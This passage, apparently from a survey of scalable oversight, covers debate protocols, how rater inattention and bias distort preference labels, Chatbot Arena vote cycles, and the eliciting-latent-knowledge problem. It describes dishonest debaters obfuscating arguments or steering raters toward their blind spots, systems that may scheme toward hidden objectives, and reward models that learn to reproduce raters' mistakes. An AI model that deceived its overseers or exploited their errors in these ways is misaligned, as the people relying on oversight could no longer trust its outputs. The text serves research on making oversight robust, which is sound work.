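Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries. That figure is the minimum, because log₂ of a million is about 20. If the circuit that judges the debate has n² gates, the bound they prove is about 43. Both numbers are small, but they count bits. Most of those bits identify the gate Bob pointed to, and the final check is a single logic operation. A person asked whether a legal clause is fair makes a different kind of judgment, and the paper leaves open how the count changes when debates include such questions. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob knows where Alice is wrong whenever she is.

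### When the honest side has limited computing power

Assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation is generous, and it may favour the dishonest one. If the honest debater needs an exponential amount of computation to defend a true answer, a real system will lose when it defends that answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit.

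They also bring human judgment into the mathematics by letting the computation under debate consult an oracle, a black box that returns a person's answer to a question. Their example is an AI system that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and only people can say what a passage means. Some well-known theorems that let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover can fail once the computation consults an oracle, but the verifier can still check the computation with the help of two competing provers.

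Their basic theorem covers a computation that takes T steps and uses S units of memory. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the verifier needs on the order of S log T. The verifier consults a human a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. The debaters also use human judgments, but they predict them from what they have learned, so only the verifier's questions take a person's time. Another theorem covers a person whose answers vary at random.

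In return, the honest debater must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check step by step given enough time. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. For many things that a capable system gets right, there may be no such argument, or none that the system can produce. Recursive debate removes the need to write everything down, because Alice expands only the part that Bob disputes, but it introduces a different problem.

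### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers between 1 and the disputed number into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But he can't tell which without finding a factor, which is impractical for a number this large. Alice can't find a factor either, but she doesn't need one to make her claims. If Bob guesses an interval, he will probably pick one where her claim is true.

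Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. Alice has broken an easy question into hard ones, and under the usual rules, Bob loses if he does not find the flaw. The rater then approves a false answer. This error is systematic because Alice can learn to argue this way whenever the honest answer would lose. If each of d rounds has q subclaims, exactly one of them false, a Bob who guesses finds the flaw in only one debate out of q^d.

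### Estimating instead of refuting

Prover-estimator debate, first circulated in 2025, no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of answers to them. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The next round repeats this for the chosen subclaim, and in the last round the rater's judgment replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she named the error's direction correctly.

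This removes the incentive to obfuscate. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob can reject the main claim on the grounds that exactly one subclaim is false, while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice pursues is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, and she gains almost nothing.

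Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove two guarantees. An honest Alice can secure a certain minimum payoff against any Bob, however powerful. And for every strategy that Alice might adopt, there is a Bob, with computing needs not too far above hers, who keeps her average payoff close to what her share of correct answers deserves. The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

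- Alice can correctly answer every subquestion that appears in her own argument, at least for nearly all of the questions she faces.
- Each claim splits into a small, fixed number of subclaims. Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q) with the number q, so ten subclaims already multiply it by about a billion.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.
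- The human judgments at the end are correct.

Stability excludes more than any other assumption. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. To overturn the claim that most do, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. In a 200-step proof where every step has to be right, a single error is enough to overturn the result, so ρ is 200. The protocol would therefore do little for the long solutions in the previous section. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-verifiable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imprecise evidence.

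The second guarantee, which protects against a dishonest Alice, holds even if the argument is unstable or Alice can't answer the subquestions. Only an honest Alice needs these two conditions, so without them the protocol may reject true answers. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because the preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities. The version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

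The guarantees also hold only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that removes both limits. Bob can either win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to dispute.

In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some claim. If the majority doesn't support it, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable, so Bob catches her at least a quarter of the time by checking one of these at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, he might have to check all 50 to find an error, so the protocol lets him reject the argument. Under this protocol, honest play is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever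 the other side does.

The chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ in each round, so it is at least 1/ρ^d over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose the error. Checking every branch would mean examining 99³, or nearly a million, final subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that this can't be improved by much, because any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to have a fair chance of finding the flaw. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic bound, which assumes that Bob already knows where the flaw is, whereas here the debaters have to look for it.

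### A rater who is wrong in unknown places

In all of these theorems, the rater's answers at the end of the debate define what is correct. At best, the debate reproduces the verdict people would reach if they worked through every branch, including any bias in how they answer the questions at the ends of the branches. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists good human input among the key assumptions in its 2025 sketch of how developers could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The concern there is systematic error, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such error in oversight.

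Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors. He assumes that the rater is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. If developers know where some of the errors are, he hopes they can deal with those by other means.

The protocol gives Bob a new power to replace the rater's answers to some questions with any answers he likes. He must choose these questions before the arguments begin, and they can make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

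Letting Bob replace a small fraction of the rater's answers protects against false claims, provided that Bob has unlimited computing power. He can correct every answer the rater gets wrong, since there are few enough of them. The debate then runs as if the rater never erred, and Alice loses. But Bob can also use this power against a true claim by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore wins only if her case survives whichever small set of answers Bob changes. Irving states the result as an equilibrium in which Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

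For example, suppose that μ consists of 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so that Bob may overwrite 100 answers. An argument that needs one particular answer fails because Bob can overwrite it, and so does a chain of a thousand steps that must all be right. An argument that appeals to the majority of 501 separate questions can survive if the correct answer to every one of them favours Alice. Even if Bob turns 100 answers against her and the rater is wrong about another 100, 301 still support her. As in prover-estimator debate, the drawback of this safety is that true claims with delicate arguments lose.

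Bob's set of questions is too large to write down, so Irving suggests a substitute. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question reaches the rater, they ask Cliff whether to reject the answer, and they reset him to the saved state each time so that his choices stay consistent. They also test Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard. If the debaters have limited computing power, Bob can protect only against errors that he can describe efficiently, and it is less clear how useful the guarantee would then be.

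### Which questions the error rate should count

Irving points out that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters send to the rater. These may be very different, because the debaters choose where each debate ends up.

Suppose that the rater answers 100 of the 10,000 natural questions incorrectly, and that debaters learn to steer four fifths of their debates toward those 100. The rater's error rate is then 1% on natural questions but about 80% on the questions that decide debates. If Alice wins debates for false claims this way, she has an incentive to continue. The rater's good record on natural questions is therefore no evidence that an ordinary debate is safe.

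Bob's power to overwrite answers should help here, but how much again depends on μ. If the 1% limit applies to natural questions, Bob can overwrite all 100 errors, but he can also overwrite the answers to any other 100 questions. An honest argument about a narrow subject may involve no more than 100 questions, so he could defeat nearly any specialised claim. If the limit applies to the questions that debates produce, honest arguments have a better chance, but this assumes that the rater is right about 99% of questions selected by two systems that are trying to win, which is much harder to believe. Developers can at least observe this second distribution in the debaters' behaviour. Irving stresses that the error rate remains an assumption in both cases.

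Wei Dai, commenting on the post, illustrated the problem with an analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program halts. The debate is about one program, but ε is measured over all programs equally. The answers relevant to this one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her answer without the oracle, which makes the oracle useless. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob gets to choose his set after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the developers save the copy after the question is set.

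Restricting the distribution to questions on the same subject would weaken this objection, since Bob could then overwrite only a small part of what matters. But the rater would have to be nearly always right on each subject separately, including those where people share a blind spot.

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε without true answers to compare with the rater's. Irving's reply did not address the halting analogy, but he suggested that larger teams with more expertise and more time could sometimes give more accurate answers, which developers who knew μ could use to estimate ε. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on the tasks they cared about, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that developers can guard against while the system still makes progress. The raters' actual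 error rate may be well above that, and the procedure would not reveal it.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single fraction was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and the rate also depends on the person and the task. Some of these conditions produce mostly random errors, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Manipulation is especially awkward for the model because, if a debater can mislead the rater, the set of wrong answers isn't fixed before the debate begins.

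UK AISI suggests running trial debates to estimate the size of the error. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's verdicts with known answers, though accuracy there may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, they could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Nobody knows what error rate would be low enough. Trials are under way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 human participants, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests automated raters on tasks with checkable answers.

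Even a rater who judges every final question correctly can approve a false conclusion. UK AISI describes a debater who defines a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next. Each subclaim is true under its own definition, but together they don't support the conclusion, and a rater who sees only one of them can't tell. Protocols that use cross-examination can catch the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate can't.

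### Evidence that fails together

Some of the researchers behind these protocols have since argued that the protocols don't suit one of their most important intended uses. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, consider AI systems that do safety research and estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such an estimate combines many studies, none of which settles the question on its own.

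Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking the task into parts still leaves questions that call for judgment, such as how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. They add that existing protocols assume a person can answer each of these questions correctly, but experts may disagree. The researchers think decomposition would still be useful if the parts were easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

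The other difficulty would remain even if people judged every part correctly. Suppose ten papers each give evidence against scheming, the odds start out even, and each result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong together, and in the extreme case they count as only one paper, which leaves odds of 3 to 1. Bob can search all ten papers without finding a false statement, because the mistake is in how Alice combined them.

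Bob could challenge the claim that the papers are independent. The rater would then have to judge how ten pieces of research depend on one another, which is the sort of question that Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong. Some dependencies are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others come from systems that share training data or from reviewers who share a bias. A group of papers can also have dependencies that don't appear between any two of them. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the task, but the rater's conclusion would then depend on who chose them.

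Prover-estimator debate partly allows for correlated errors. Bob's probabilities cover combinations of answers, and the definition of stability holds however the errors are related. In the drug example, where ρ is 4, a 10% chance of error in each study means at most a 40% chance that the majority verdict is wrong, even if all the errors come from one source. With 99 studies and independent errors, the chance would be far below 1%. The guarantee gives the same 40% bound in both cases, but someone deciding whether to release a system would need to know which case they were in.

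## Comparisons in which the rater's attention misses the difference

Debate helps a rater by having someone point out the fault. A rater who compares two outputs alone gets no such help and may never look at it. Xing models these labels with a small change to the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-odds that the rater picks output A over output B become

log-odds = b + a·δ.

Here δ is the true difference in value, A's minus B's, as the rater would judge it after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier a is how strongly that difference affects the label. It is nonnegative and can vary from pair to pair. The default b covers whatever pushes the rater toward one output regardless of the difference, such as its position on the screen, its format or what the rater expected beforehand. If b is zero and a is the same for every pair, a takes the place of β and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

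### Why a sensible rater may not look

The formula borrows from rational inattention, a theory in economics about people who decide how much to find out before they choose. Finding out more leads to better choices but takes effort. The rater settles on the way of looking and choosing that maximises

expected value of the choice − κ × information,

where κ is the cost of a unit of information, and "information" measures how closely the choice depends on the evidence. In the solution, the log-odds for a given state of the evidence are the difference in value divided by κ, plus a term for how often the rater picks A overall. So a is 1/κ, and the rater's general tendency to pick A acts as a default.

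For example, suppose a rater expects the more polished of two answers to be better by 2 with 80% probability, and worse by 2 otherwise, and κ is 1. The rater's best strategy then has default log-odds of 2.13 in favour of the polished answer. When that answer is better, the rater picks it 98% of the time. When it is worse, the log-odds fall to 2.13 − 2 = 0.13, and the rater still picks it 53% of the time. A rater who started out more than 88% sure that the polished answer was better would do best not to look at all. Both raters are acting sensibly, since further checking would on average take more effort than it was worth. But their errors are systematic, because they fall mainly on polished answers that have a fault.

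Xing says that this theory motivates the formula but does not imply it. The theory gives log-odds for one state of the evidence, and averaging over states does not generally preserve the formula. If the rater already knew which output was better, the theory predicts they would pick it every time, and the logistic curve would not apply. The formula is exact when the evidence is fixed but unknown to the rater in advance and when the rater's best plan leaves some chance of picking either output, as in the 80% example. Even then, the theory ties the default to the rater's expectations and to κ, while Xing lets it take any value so that it can also cover effects of order and format. The results below are therefore about the formula and don't depend on whether raters are rational.

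### Close in value or hidden from view

Xing's central distinction is between outputs that are close in value and outputs whose difference is hidden from the rater. Labels alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. For example, the following invented cases produce identical labels.

| Pair | True difference δ | Multiplier a | Default b | Log-odds | Better output wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in value | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
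| Hidden difference | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Difference offset by polish | 5 | 0.5 | −2.4 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

A reward model that assumes β = 1 estimates the gap as 0.1 in all three cases. This is correct for the close pair, where picking the worse output does little harm, but fifty times too small for the other two. The second row could describe two fluent medical answers, one of which gives a dangerous dose that few raters think to check. It could also describe a rater who has time to read only 40 steps of a 2,000-step solution.

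In the third row, the rater notices much of the difference, but the worse answer reads so much better that the two effects nearly cancel. A slightly larger default would reverse the majority. Xing advises developers to be especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety, because a hidden difference is most plausible in those cases.

### When no single score fits

Inattention does little harm to the learned ranking if it is the same on every pair. With a = 0.2 throughout and no defaults, outputs worth 0, 1 and 10 receive scores of 0, 0.2 and 2. The order and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, but developers need more labels to measure them.

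Defaults can also fit a score perfectly, which is worse. Suppose each output has a fixed amount of polish, and the default for a pair is the difference in polish. An output's fitted score is then a times its value plus its polish. If a polished answer is worth 5 less than a plain one, a is 0.2 and the polish adds 1.5, the log-odds in favour of the worse answer are −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and it wins 62% of comparisons. The reward model fits these labels exactly, so checking how well it predicts them would not reveal the problem.

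Unequal attention usually does leave a trace. If every output has a single score, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero, because each score enters once with a plus and once with a minus:

(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0.

Xing proves the converse too. If the sum is zero around every loop, some set of scores fits all the log-odds exactly. Otherwise none does, and the labels contain a cyclic component that a reward model has to discard. This component can exist even when the majorities form a consistent order, with no case where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the log-odds around a loop can still have a nonzero sum.

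In Xing's three-item example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and the developers compare each pair equally often. Let ε be a small number.

| Pair | True difference | Multiplier | Log-odds for the better item | Better item wins (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% |

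In each pair, most raters prefer the better item. But the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, instead of the zero that any set of scores would give. For small ε, the Bradley-Terry fit is the set of scores whose gaps come closest to the log-odds in squared error. With C fixed at zero, A scores 8ε/3 and B scores 10ε/3, so the fitted model ranks B first, although A is the best item and beats B in direct comparisons. B scores higher because raters easily see its advantage over C, while A wins both of its comparisons narrowly. The order is still wrong when Xing solves the fit exactly for ε = 0.4, where the log-odds are no longer small.

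The result depends on which pairs the developers choose to compare. If they compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A ahead by 2ε/7. The order changes once that pair appears more than twice as often as each of the others. So two teams with the same raters and unlimited labels could get opposite rankings of A and B.

The example can arise in practice only if C's fault is easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. This could happen if B and C share a layout, so that a reader spots the line where they differ, while A presents its argument in a different order. The example proves only that correct majorities don't guarantee a correct ranking, and how common such patterns are is an empirical question.

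### What more labels can and cannot settle

A more flexible reward model would not solve the problem, because the labels don't contain enough information to separate value, attention and defaults. For any values of the outputs and any attention multipliers a, setting the default term to b = log-odds − a·δ for each pair, where δ is the difference in value, reproduces the labels exactly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from biases, applied to raters.

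If there are no defaults, the majority in each pair favors the better output, but developers still can't tell from the labels how much better it is. In the three-item example, values of 100, 1 and 0 fit the labels as well as 2, 1 and 0, with different multipliers. Developers who were sure there were no defaults could rank the three items correctly by counting majorities. That is little use for training a language model, because the reward model has to score new outputs that nobody has compared.

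Suppose the developers have an easier task. They know a, there is no default, and they want to learn only whether the difference is δ or −δ. Xing proves that to keep the chance of error at or below α, they need at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (a²δ²) labels.

Halving the rater's attention therefore quadruples this minimum. With α = 5%, the close pair and the hidden pair in the first table each need at least 324 labels, because a·δ is 0.1 for both. A simple majority vote would need about 1,100. Raising the hidden pair's multiplier from 0.02 to 1 would make a single label right 99% of the time. The close pair can't be improved this way because its multiplier is already 1.

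Developers who spend their labelling budget on evenly split pairs learn almost nothing from each additional label if the split is even because raters don't see the difference. At a = 0 the labels are coin tosses, which are as unpredictable as labels can be but carry no information about value. Under the standard model it would still seem sensible to request more of these comparisons, because a label is most informative about the difference when the two outputs are almost equally likely to win. Xing extends the limit to whole sets of possible reward functions and to developers who choose each comparison in light of earlier labels. These developers can select pairs that raters see more clearly, but selection can't replace attention on a pair where the difference stays hidden.

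### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons, and kept connected pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The best set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, measured by squared size and weighted by votes. Some variation would be left unexplained by chance even if a single score per model were correct. Xing estimated how much by simulating 2,000 datasets from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, which left an average of 2.5% unexplained. Only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%, so we can reject the hypothesis that one score per model explains the votes.

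The misfit is small. Xing's theory predicts that a single score loses information equal to one eighth of the cyclic component, which is 0.0038 bits per vote here. The measured loss was 0.0034 bits, or about 0.0013 after a rough allowance for sampling noise. No single loop of three models stood out. The evidence weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides (p = 0.06), and it disappeared when that analysis included pairs with few votes.

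Inattention is only one possible cause of the cycles, because the votes pool many people and many prompts. A cycle can arise even if every voter pays full attention. If one third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of 0.69, and they add up to 2.08 around the loop. This cycle comes entirely from differences in taste. Prompts can have the same effect if one pair of models is compared mostly on programming questions and another mostly on requests for poems. Xing acknowledges that pooling could produce the cycles, and describes the result as consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it.

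Raters can still identify the best model when their votes don't rank all the models consistently. In another Arena dataset, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in direct comparisons, even though the votes as a whole did not satisfy a total ordering.

A much larger dataset suggests a different pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a log of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to estimate how steeply the log-odds of winning rise with the gap in scores. Compared with the slope for unrelated models, the slope was 1.37 times as steep for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against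 shared opponents implied 60.3%. A smaller dataset from a year later suggested the same pattern.

Bakshi and colleagues regard this as evidence against the attention account, which in their view predicts less decisive votes when two outputs are hard to tell apart. This is a fair objection to the idea that similarity hides differences, but less clearly one to Xing's formula, which doesn't specify which pairs have high multipliers. Two near-copies could be easy to compare, because the reader only has to look at the few places where they differ. The finding confirms that the slope varies between pairs, as the three-item example requires.

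Bakshi and colleagues instead consider correlated noise as the explanation. If a voter dislikes a style that two related models share, the dislike lowers the voter's ratings of both answers equally and cancels out of the comparison. A slope of 1.37 would require a correlation of about 0.47 between a voter's errors on the two answers, or more if errors on unrelated models are correlated too. They also found that similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did.

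Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. A voter who misses a difference may well call a tie, so an analysis that drops ties could exclude the votes in which attention failed. When Bakshi and colleagues included ties in a statistical model, with a separate term for them, the multiplier for versions of the same model fell from 1.37 to 1.21, while the other two multipliers barely changed.

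Bakshi and colleagues used four language models as raters, and their results show how pooling prompts can distort the evidence. The models chose between two or three answers. If each answer has a single score, the odds of choosing answer A over answer B shouldn't depend on the third answer. When the researchers pooled all prompts, replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of B raised the log-odds of A over B by 0.10. Within prompts, the average change was 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four models still showed a clear effect.

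These departures had little effect on Arena's rankings. Correcting for related models moved no model by more than 8 points on the leaderboard's scale, and no two related models swapped places. When Bakshi and colleagues instead followed Xing and fitted a separate multiplier for every pair, predictions of new votes hardly improved, and they got worse for pairs that were not in the fitting data. Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to reward models. Arena ranks models over many prompts, and about 89% of its votes compare unrelated models, whereas reward models score single answers to a given prompt, and developers often train them on pairs of answers from the same model.

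### What response times and gaze add

Arena has no independent record of which answer was better, so Xing reanalysed an experiment with known correct answers from *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017). Twenty-five people memorised the angle of a line, then saw two other lines and chose the one whose angle was closer. Each person did this 1,344 times over four days, without a time limit, while a camera tracked their eyes. They received a dollar for each correct answer in a random sample of trials. On average, they chose correctly 86% of the time and took 1.8 seconds per choice.

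In the 31,854 trials that Xing analysed, the same difference in quality affected some people's labels much more than others'. On a scale where the lines could differ in quality by up to 3, the slope of the log-odds ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. With a difference of 1 and no default, the first would pick the better line 61% of the time and the second 94%. Xing includes eyesight and effort in the multiplier along with attention, so the slopes don't measure attention alone.

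A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which line was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing recommends that developers collect response times, hoping this will help them tell near-ties from large differences that raters missed.

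The experiment doesn't show that response times can distinguish a small difference from a large one that the rater sees poorly. It varied the size of the difference but had no condition in which a large difference was hard to see. In the standard model of such choices, which Tavares and colleagues extend, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, at a speed equal to the difference times a constant. A small difference seen clearly and a large one seen poorly can give the same speed, and therefore the same pattern of choices and response times.

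Developers could test this more directly by changing the rater's attention. They could give some raters a critique or more time on the same pair and compare their labels with those of unassisted raters. If the multiplier on the hidden pair rose from 0.02 to 0.2, the better output would win 73% of comparisons instead of 52.5%. A close pair that raters already see clearly would stay near an even split. In the earlier OpenAI experiment, critiques helped raters find more planted flaws, which suggests that attention can be changed this way, though a misleading critique could also make labels less accurate.

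For a given difference in quality, an extra second spent looking at one line went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in quality. People might look longer at a line they already favor, but gaze can also influence the choice. In a further experiment, Tavares and colleagues influenced where 20 people looked by showing one line earlier and ending the trial once they had looked at it for 0.8 seconds and at the other for 0.2. Choices shifted toward the line they had looked at longer.

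A rater can therefore look longer at an output without examining it more critically. In the model that Tavares and colleagues fitted, a line's quality gets only 36% of its full weight while the person isn't looking at it. The resulting bias grows with the quality of the two lines, so a fixed default like Xing's only approximates it. The bias needn't be a simple mistake, since *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* reproduces it with a model that allocates limited attention optimally.

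### Correcting single labels and auditing raters

Two proposals from 2026 try to deal with unreliable labels after raters have given them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change the assumed consistency β for each label. Their leading example is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken woman concerned with discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An automated rater estimates the probability D that such a bias affected the label, and the reward model uses

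β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The estimate concerns the answer that the rater chose, so someone who avoids the trap keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They generated the labels rather than collecting them from people, and the biased answer won three times out of four. In the larger dataset, a language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and 1.8% after training with a fixed β of 1. Training with the adjusted β raised this to 67.6%.

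The method works by letting a few trusted labels outweigh many suspect ones. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher fitted score only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. In Xing's terms, the method treats a default as if it were low attention. If all the raters made the same mistake, the method could weaken the wrong preference but never reverse it, because β can't be negative.

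It also needs an automated rater that recognises the bias. The correct-answer rate rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the rater detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The rater would have to notice a wrong dose in a fluent answer for itself, which is harder than recognising a well-known fallacy.

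Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for patterns across many labels instead. They focus on the rater's state, including mood and attention, and mainly on the effects of stress and distressing material. If 20% of labels come from raters in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 points. Labels from raters who share working conditions are also less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 raters in groups of 200 give one label each, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are as informative as about 48 independent ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation.

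They predict that strained raters increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Their audit would check whether labels drift during a work session, after a run of distressing prompts, or when the instructions change. Stable labels, after allowing for topic, model version and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Testing this directly requires records that companies keep private. Their planned pilot uses 200 prompts and three public versions of one model, and it would test their measures of writing style, not whether stress has any effect.

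Fatigue and stress might affect the results of such an audit differently. Suppose two pairs have log-odds of 2 and 1 in the morning. If fatigue halves the multiplier by evening, the log-odds fall to 1 and 0.5, and the majority choice stays the same for both pairs. If stress instead adds a default of −1.5, they become 0.5 and −0.5, and the majority choice reverses for the second pair. Real raters could show both effects at once, and the comparison only works if the morning and evening pairs are similar.

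This kind of audit can reveal a shift even if no one recognises the fault in a particular answer, but it doesn't identify which labels to correct. Adjusting β changes particular labels, but it wouldn't correct a preference for warmer answers unless the automated rater counted that preference as a bias. Ordinary testing could also miss the preference. Developers usually check a reward model against labels they held back from training, and if the same strained raters gave those labels, the reward model's judgments will match them.

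## How label errors become approval of subtly wrong outputs

A wrong label starts to matter when a reward model extends the raters' mistake to unlabelled outputs. It matters more once training moves the policy toward the outputs that the reward model overrates.

### The truth or the rater's verdict

Suppose that raters pick the better output in a share p of some kind of comparison, and that a reward model predicts a share q. The average loss per label on those comparisons is

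h(p) + KL(p, q).

Here h(p) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are and does not depend on the reward model. KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction q is from the raters' behaviour p and is zero only when the two are equal. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore brings q to p whether or not the raters are right.

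In the earlier robot calculation, the better clip won only 38% of comparisons when the hand hovered in front of the ball. A reward model that scored those clips by what actually happened would predict 80%, as it does for other clips. Its average loss on them would be 1.08, against 0.66 for a model that predicts 38%. Since these comparisons made up a tenth of the dataset, the overall loss of the model that predicts 80% would be about 0.04 higher. With few labels, or with a strong penalty on complicated models, training might not detect such a small difference, though more labels make it easier to detect.

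Fitting random error improves a reward model's predictions much less than fitting systematic error. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped at random, predicting 80% instead of 74% would raise the model's loss by only 0.01 per label. No feature of the outputs indicates which labels were flipped, so a model can copy the flips only by memorising individual pairs, which doesn't help on new ones. By contrast, learning that hovering hands win improves the prediction on every new comparison of that kind.

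*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same choice for a system that answers questions. An imaginary AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and the camera is tampered with so that it still shows the diamond in place. To forecast that picture, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to use this information when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

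"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into terms people use, so it reports that the diamond has been stolen. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, so it reports that the diamond is safe. People can supply labels only for situations they understand, where the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. If the labels contain a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

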